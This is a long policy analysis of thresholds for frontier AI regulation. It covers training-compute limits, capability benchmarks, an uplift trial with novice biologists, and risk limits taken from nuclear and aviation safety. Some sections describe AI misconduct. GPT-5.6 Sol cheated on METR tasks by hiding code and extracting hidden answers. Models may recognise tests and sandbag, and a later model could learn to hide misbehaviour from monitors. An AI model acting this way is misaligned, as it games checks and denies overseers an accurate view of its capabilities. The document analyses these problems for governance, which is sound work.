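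Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to multiplying compute by between about 1.8 and 5.3 each year. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

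| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 30 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

A regulator that reviewed its threshold every two years would keep up at the slow rate but fall far behind at the fast one. Even an accurate average might mislead the regulator, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and efficiency at helping someone make a pathogen could improve faster or slower than efficiency at predicting text.

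Supporters of compute-based regulation have acknowledged this erosion from the start. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concedes that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such measures over time. The usual answer is to let a regulator update the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. To keep catching models of the same capability, the regulator would have to lower it as methods improve. But cheaper chips and better methods also let more developers cross any given threshold, which is an argument for raising it. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at withstanding misuse, which would make a given capability less dangerous. A regulator can tell from the fall in compute costs how quickly capabilities spread, but someone still has to judge which capabilities matter.

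One proposal is to set thresholds in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for gains in efficiency. If training methods had become three times as efficient each year since 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 9 × 10²⁵ in 2023 terms. This would keep the threshold at a roughly constant level of capability, but experts who chose different performance tests would calculate different rates of efficiency improvement. Effective compute would therefore lose much of the objectivity that made compute attractive. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now.

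### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training added little to the total. Fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. They also argued that the known scaling laws describe only pre-training, and that recounting every time someone fine-tuned a model would be impractical.

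The first of these reasons has become weaker. Since late 2024, developers have put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning would be below a 10²⁵ threshold if only pre-training counted, but above it under a cumulative rule, with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The cumulative rule is better here because counting only pre-training would reward developers for moving compute into a later stage.

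GPT-5 shows that more training compute no longer reliably means a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns at the time from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another huge pre-training run. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would very probably catch both models, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could catch GPT-4.5 and miss GPT-5. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, and its estimates are uncertain because OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model.

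A model can also improve after training if it gets more computing time for each answer. It can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could lift a model from below a training threshold to the level of models above it. However, a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it without better techniques. Inference scaling is still a problem for training thresholds, and adding the extra compute to the total doesn't solve it.

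The 400-billion-parameter model illustrates why. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Having the model attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, takes 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the training compute. The extra attempts might greatly improve the model's chance of success without changing which side of the threshold it is on. Counting everyone's use, however, would add too much. If customers generate a trillion tokens a day, their use overtakes the training compute in 45 days, so a popular chatbot would soon count for more than a stronger model with few users. As *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes, a threshold that included this compute would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

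Distillation may be the hardest case for a compute count. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of training text for a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³. Even if the rule counts both, the total is less than a tenth of 10²⁵. To cover the student, the rule would have to count the teacher's own training as well, but it would then also cover many harmless students.

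*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists efficiency gains, inference, distillation and fine-tuning as the ways compute thresholds erode, but it draws mostly on work from 2024 rather than new measurements. Estimates of the size of the effect are also fairly old. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that methods applied after pre-training can improve capabilities by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. It suggests adding a safety buffer by setting the threshold below the level of real concern. A tenfold buffer would cover the lower part of that range, but would also bring many more models under the rule.

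### How many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and two had taken more than 10²⁶. To forecast how those numbers would grow, they projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to increase about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

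The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals, while the last counts only new models.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
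| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

If the median is about right, more than 30 new models will exceed the European threshold in 2026 and nearly 50 will in 2028. A regulator with only enough staff to examine a handful of models a year would fall behind. The law may cover fewer models than this, because some will never be on the European market and others may not be general-purpose. But it could also cover more, because a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own.

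I'd treat the intervals with caution.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. However, they had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this was an easy test. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing compute among models as they did before 2024, and the shift towards reinforcement learning may have changed that.

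The forecast is hard to check against what has happened since, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have published very little about training compute. Outsiders have to infer it from price, speed and reports about data centres. They can usually tell that a flagship model is above 10²⁵, but their estimates are much less reliable around 10²⁶, where an error of a factor of two can change which side of the threshold a model falls on.

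### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A regulator could keep the number of covered models manageable by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run to date, as in the last column of the table. For the next three months, the rule would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. The median forecast under this rule stays at 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker proposed a similar threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures so that compute would not be the only criterion.

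A moving threshold suits a regulator worried mainly about unknown risks, because nobody has experience with the largest models, while last year's have had a year of public use. It suits a regulator worried about a particular capability much less well. If the largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ and the 400-billion-parameter model is covered. Once a rival completes a run of 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁵ and an identical new model is not covered, although it would be just as useful to a terrorist.

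The rule also makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. A company planning a run would need to know the size of the largest one so far, which a competitor may be keeping secret. A percentile threshold would also fall if thousands of hobbyists released small models, because the top 1% would then include more models, even if nothing had changed at the frontier.

### Thresholds on the company

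*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than individual models. One possible trigger is a company's spending on AI research and development, instead of training compute. A company could not escape such a rule by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because both would appear in the same budget. The rule would also cover models used internally and never released. Some duties, such as protecting employees who report dangers, apply more naturally to a company than to a model.

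Revenue is easier to audit than research spending but a worse guide to what a company is building. A supermarket chain can have high revenue and no frontier model, and a well-funded laboratory could train one before it sells anything. Research spending is harder to audit because someone has to define which research counts as AI, and companies would have a reason to classify it as something else or move it to an affiliate. Both measures miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

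California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁶ run costs $70 million, so the cost test would have been stricter, covering only models above about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They also cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The compute needed to reach $100 million would therefore have risen to nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, while better algorithms made smaller models more capable. A fixed dollar threshold protects small developers, but the models it exempts become more dangerous each year.

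A rule could instead cover any company that either trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP or spends more than a set amount on AI research. A developer that relied on post-training would probably be covered because of its budget, and a new entrant with one very large training run would be covered because of its compute. The distilling firm would still fall below both thresholds, so the regulator would also need the power to cover a model based on its capabilities.

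### Which decisions compute can support

Compute is still a reasonable way to decide who is covered, provided that being covered imposes little burden. Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than covering a harmless one, and most of the changes since 2024 make missing one more likely. This favours a low threshold with light duties over a high threshold with heavy ones. It also favours frequent review and another way to bring in models below the threshold.

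Training compute is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a developer needs, except for precautions that must be in place before anyone can test the model, such as protecting the weights during a very large training run. Heim and Koessler would let developers relax these precautions if tests later showed they were unnecessary. This seems right, because high training compute is a reason for caution only until better evidence is available.

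Compute should have almost no role in deciding whether a model may be released. Two models can have the same compute total even if one has had extensive safety training and the other none. A total below 10²⁵ FLOP is also no evidence of safety if the developer distilled the model from a much larger one. The release decision requires finding out what the model can do.

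## Can a model's capabilities be measured precisely enough to set a threshold?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks. Most developers therefore have to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon. Testing this directly would be unsafe, so they run safer tests and infer the answer from the results. Two careful teams with the same concern could disagree at almost every step of this process.

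### From threat model to pass mark

A capability threshold starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm and how. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to build one. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how an AI model might contribute. Or they can begin with something a model does well and ask how people might misuse it. They then choose the capability that matters most, find tests for it and decide which result counts as crossing the threshold.

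The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds of six member companies and finds that they vary only slightly. A model generally crosses the threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

The companies define "other available resources" differently. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools are publicly available. A new model might be far more helpful than a search engine was in 2021 but only slightly more helpful than last year's free chatbot, so it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. A fixed baseline year stops developers from treating each model as a small step beyond the last while the total help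 keeps growing. But it may become less relevant over time, and the Forum leaves the choice open. The Forum also concedes that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer has to use its own judgement.

Developers choose tests by looking for bottlenecks, the stages of making a weapon that would defeat most people who tried. They might test whether a model can help someone acquire materials or work out why an experiment failed. The Forum advises against relying on any single test, but it isn't clear which combination of results would be enough. A developer whose model does well on three tests out of five has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

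Developers also have to decide how much effort testers should put into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance. *Common Elements* quotes several companies' approaches. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told testers to use versions of the model without safety training, because attackers might get round the safeguards or steal the weights. Microsoft matches the testers' resources to those of the attacker in the threat model. OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since someone may find a better technique after release. A lower bound can prove that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it is still below one.

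Scoring requires further choices, such as how many attempts the model gets and whether a shortcut counts as a solution. The developer also has to decide how far below the point of danger to set the threshold. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for companies writing their own policies, includes safety margins to account for uncertainty. The right margin depends on how wrong the tests might be, which is hard to know.

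### Developers that published a number

Most developers avoid stating a pass mark. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it considers flexibility important while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. *Common Elements* names Magic and xAI as the two companies that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.)

Magic is a start-up that builds coding models. Its policy, as *Common Elements* quotes it, sets a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Once a model exceeds 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the tests aren't adequate by then, Magic promises to halt development until they are.

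Magic's policy uses a score of 50% on a set of contest problems as an easily measured sign that a small company is catching up with the leaders and should start testing as they do. The policy doesn't depend on the ability to solve half the problems being dangerous in itself. The trigger is less exact than it looks, because LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time and the clause doesn't specify an edition, so 50% on one edition may be harder to reach than 50% on another. Whether the new tests are "adequate" is also a matter of judgement.

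xAI applied numbers to the release decision itself. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August of that year, the company set two conditions for deploying a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

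The first condition came from a threat model. xAI had divided the process of making a biological or chemical weapon into critical steps, including planning, evading supply controls and obtaining materials, and restricted its models from giving substantial help with any step.

Both limits reappeared in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December. In both documents, xAI said it planned to add more thresholds of this kind, but its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither limit. xAI now releases a model if it finds the risks acceptable, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

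The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, urged Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable.

### What a good score can leave out

xAI's old limits were objective but revealed little about danger. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries, which is within the limit. If those answers are spread evenly and each new attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who rewords a question 20 times has a 56% chance of getting an answer. The answers may also be concentrated. In a set of 100 questions, the four that the model answers could be the only four about the hardest step in making a weapon.

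A model's test results depend heavily on how the tester prompts it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August document, noted that xAI hadn't said whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) later reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under adversarial attack. But xAI tested the underlying model with a set of single-message jailbreaks, and a real attacker can send follow-up messages.

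The limit on dishonesty was even less informative. A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have passed. Whether such a model escapes its developer's control also depends on how capable it is and who is watching it, and MASK measures neither. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the two limits near-meaningless as evidence of safety. It also quotes xAI's view that the MASK results of one coding model "do not currently pose serious concerns", because xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The limit contained no exception for coding models, so xAI was still using its judgement about whether a fixed number mattered.

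Researchers who design tests for people call a test reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what its users want to know. Making a test easier to score often makes it more reliable but less valid, because it becomes less like the real activity.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, scoring changed one result by a factor of more than 20, though it looks like the most mechanical step in measuring a model. METR (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on a set of software tasks. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

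GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counts attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
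|---|---:|---:|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Each method is defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do what the task required, but it underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but finding a hidden answer also takes skill, and a regulator worried about hacking might care about that skill. Discarding the attempts counts them as neither, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have revealed the most about the model.

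A rule that applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method and cover it under the other two. Two auditors with identical transcripts could reach opposite results unless the rule specified how to treat cheating, which its drafters could have done only if they had expected a model to cheat so much. The rule would also have to standardize the wording of prompts and tasks, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

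METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI put the model below even the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, but treated it as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. These conclusions may well be right, but METR reached its own by judgement, without a robust measurement.

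Measurements without this problem are imprecise too. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, a nearly fivefold range.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to some of them and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions.

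The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, and their completion rate was higher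 at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Too few people finished the core tasks for the main comparison to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

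Now suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that gives novices a twofold uplift. The interval includes 2, but it also includes 1, which would mean no help at all, and values below 1, which would mean that the models got in the way. The rule has no answer until someone decides how to treat the uncertainty:

- If the safeguards apply when the best estimate is at least 2, the models are exempt, because the estimate is 1.42.
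- If they apply unless the developer can rule out a twofold uplift, the models are covered, because the interval extends to 2.62.
- If they apply only once a regulator has shown a twofold uplift, the models are exempt by a wide margin.

Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies roughly a 13% chance of a twofold uplift. Laboratory results cannot settle whether that chance justifies the safeguards, because the answer depends on how bad the harm would be and what the safeguards cost.

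A larger trial would narrow the interval. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. A larger trial would also take time, and models change quickly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight weeks of this trial, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case from frontier models.

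The researchers also had to revise some pass marks. Few participants met the accuracy standard for the first task, handling small volumes of liquid, so on the second day the researchers introduced an easier one to let people move on. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original because they had been able to supply only limited material. They made that change before learning who had been in which group, so they couldn't have been trying to favour one. Still, a regulator copying the trial would have to decide which version of the pass mark to write into law.

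### Expert scores and novice results

The models in this trial did very well on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, so o3 would have crossed a threshold of "better than experts on a virology test". Yet the group in the trial that could use o3 and other models did no better on the main measure.

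Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The other is that novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, whereas experts write benchmark questions. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Written tests may therefore overstate how much a model helps an untrained person, while the trial may understate what a more practised user could do.

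These models would have counted as dangerous under a capability threshold defined by a written test, but not under one defined by this trial's main result. Which threshold to use depends on which kind of attacker is the concern.

### How benchmarks wear out

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when every new model scores close to the maximum, so it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Saturation is a particular problem for safety thresholds because most dangerous-capability tests are better for ruling out a capability than for confirming it. A model that can't answer basic questions about a process probably can't guide someone through it, but a model that answers all of them may or may not be able to. A saturated test therefore no longer provides reassurance, but it doesn't show that models are dangerous either.

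In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, members of Epoch AI's benchmarking team argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems and that AI can help create new benchmarks faster. This helps researchers tracking progress more than it helps regulators, because someone still has to decide which score on a new, harder test corresponds to the old limit.

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. LiveCodeBench tries to avoid this by continually adding recent contest problems, and found that some models did much worse on problems published after the models' release. Keeping the questions secret also helps, but then outsiders can't check the score or the quality of the questions.

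The tests used to measure capabilities can be poor. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) rechecked MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. In the virology section, 57% of the questions examined contained errors. A model that knew every correct answer could miss a 90% pass mark on a test with that many errors.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Developers have a commercial reason to aim for high scores on general benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a popular public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A company that tries many variants and publishes the best result will make its model look better than it is, even if every score is accurate.

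Safety limits usually give developers a reason to lower their scores. A developer that has to keep its answer rate below 1 in 20 can train the model to refuse questions resembling those in the test. This lowers the score, but the model may still answer slightly different questions. Magic's 50% trigger may be less exposed to this problem, since a company selling a coding model wants a high coding score and would have to give up good publicity to stay below the trigger.

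### Models that recognise a test

AI models, like people, can behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model may recognise a test because the questions often look artificial. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

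A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but it could behave better than usual in a test of its honesty, or deliberately do worse than it can in a test of a dangerous skill. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and it undermines the assumption behind every pass mark that a low score reflects low ability. Testers can make tests more like ordinary use, or train the model on the task to see whether its score jumps, but neither method can prove that the model is hiding nothing.

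METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning extensively about the test environment. It found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring. The misbehaviour was obvious, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It says tests before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean result from a future model could therefore mean that it is safer or that it is better at hiding misbehaviour, and a numerical limit based on that result couldn't separate the two cases.

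### Early-warning marks

Defenders of capability thresholds reply that a threshold doesn't need an exact measurement if it leaves enough room for error. A developer can run a cheap, crude test and set the threshold low enough that a model reaches it well before becoming dangerous. When a model crosses it, the developer runs better tests or starts preparing early.

Many frameworks already work this way. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies well behind the leaders, lets a company rely on low-cost tests while its models stay below a general capability threshold. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company has to test more thoroughly and adopt safeguards. Magic's coding trigger works similarly. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy on "alert thresholds", which require the company's governance bodies to review and approve a response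 plan.

Some early triggers avoid measuring dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. Microsoft repeats its preliminary tests at least every six months. A date is about as objective as a trigger can be, and it can't become saturated.

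G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitively below the threshold. This method takes little effort, but it depends on the other company's assessment being right and on G42 having elicited its own model's full capabilities.

If a regulator sets a threshold low to allow for measurement error, duties can begin before they are needed. Suppose the real concern begins at a time horizon of 40 hours and the measurement error is like that for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where the top of the interval was a little over twice the estimate. A cautious regulator would set the threshold at about 18 hours. If time horizons double every four months, models will reach that threshold four or five months before they reach 40 hours. With the wider interval from METR's standard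 scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, the threshold would have to be about 11 hours, and the duties would begin seven months early. These margins allow only for random error. If METR should have counted that model's cheating as success, its true horizon was at least 24 times the standard estimate, and no practical margin would have been wide enough.

Early marks also produce many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. If two of 42 models are dangerous, a mark that catches both but also flags a quarter of the harmless ones will raise 12 alarms, ten of them false. A false alarm is a small burden if it means a week of further testing, but a much larger one if it delays a release for months or leads a developer to block legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic has accepted some of this burden by adopting safeguards as a precaution when its tests could not rule out a capability.

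Early-warning scores are less useful to the leading developers, whose models have already passed most of them. Several leading models scored above 70% on LiveCodeBench by mid-2025, well beyond Magic's 50% threshold. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology and cybersecurity, so the next threshold in those areas is Critical. A score that models have already passed can't help OpenAI decide whether a model has reached that level.

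## Can a numerical limit on risk replace judgement?

A capability test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but not how many people would try or how much harm they would do. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, it might forbid a developer to release a model that raises the annual chance of a catastrophic attack by more than one in 1,000. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used limits of this kind since the 1980s.

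### Limits in other industries

The table shows some of the limits that Koessler and colleagues and Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, collected.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
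| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁴ per year, acceptable at 10⁻⁶ |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁹ per year, acceptable at 10⁻¹¹ |

Nobody can fly a plane for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) to check whether it meets the aviation limit. Engineers instead break an accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, then combine their rates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails.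 A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose a plant has three backup pumps, any one of which can cool the reactor, and each fails to start one time in 1,000. Engineers can measure that rate by testing pumps. If the failures are independent, all three pumps will fail together one time in a billion. But if one pump failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, such as a flood, the chance is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The estimate therefore depends on good failure data and on an engineer's judgement about what could make the pumps fail together.

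Frontier AI lacks both the data and a settled list of failures. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose model operates in open-ended environments and its errors can be hard to see. Attackers also make it less reasonable to assume that safeguards fail independently, because someone who gets past one safeguard will try the same method on the next.

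Even with good failure data, a regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators often plot a limit as a curve, with the number of deaths on one axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that deadly on the other. If the limit is one accident killing ten people in 10,000 years and one killing 1,000 people in a million years, the average is 0.001 deaths a year at both points. A regulator that considers one large disaster worse than many small accidents would draw a steeper curve. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

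Regulators also differ in how strictly they apply these numbers. Behrens and Özcan report that US nuclear operators must show that they meet the core-damage limit, while the British regulator relies less on numbers and judges each plant individually. If a plant's risk falls between the two British limits in the table, the operator has to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and someone has to judge what counts as "grossly".

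### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using a limit on risk mainly to work out where to set capability thresholds. A regulator or developer would first decide which harms the limit covers, over what period and where. US nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles, but someone could use an AI model to cause harm anywhere. Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period might fit the business cycle, although it would leave out a biological weapon that took three years to build.

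In the second step, the developer builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. Mapping every pathway is probably infeasible for a general-purpose technology, so the paper suggests starting with a few important scenarios. In the third step, the developer uses the map to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back within the limit. That capability becomes the threshold, and crossing it triggers those safeguards.

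If the limit is one in 1,000 a year and ten people a year seriously try to cause a biological catastrophe, a model reaches the limit when it adds one in 10,000 to each person's chance of success. If safeguards reliably stop nine attempts out of ten, the developer can tolerate a model that would otherwise add one in 1,000. The developer still has to find a test result that corresponds to this much help, which raises all the difficulties of the laboratory trial described earlier.

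The number of people who would try is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from one to 100, the tolerable increase without safeguards ranges from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Developers know little about this number. Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors, while companies hold the information about their models.

The proposal would also have the developer estimate the risk before a release and compare it directly with the limit. This could reveal that a capability threshold was out of date or set at the wrong level. An estimate above the limit would not automatically block the release, but the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto, or run more thorough tests with outside evaluators.

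Koessler and colleagues do not recommend treating a numerical limit as a strict rule, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts are poor at estimating the chance of rare disasters, let alone disasters nobody has imagined. A strict rule would also strengthen the incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the whole risk. Koessler and colleagues would give the limit more weight if estimates became more reliable.

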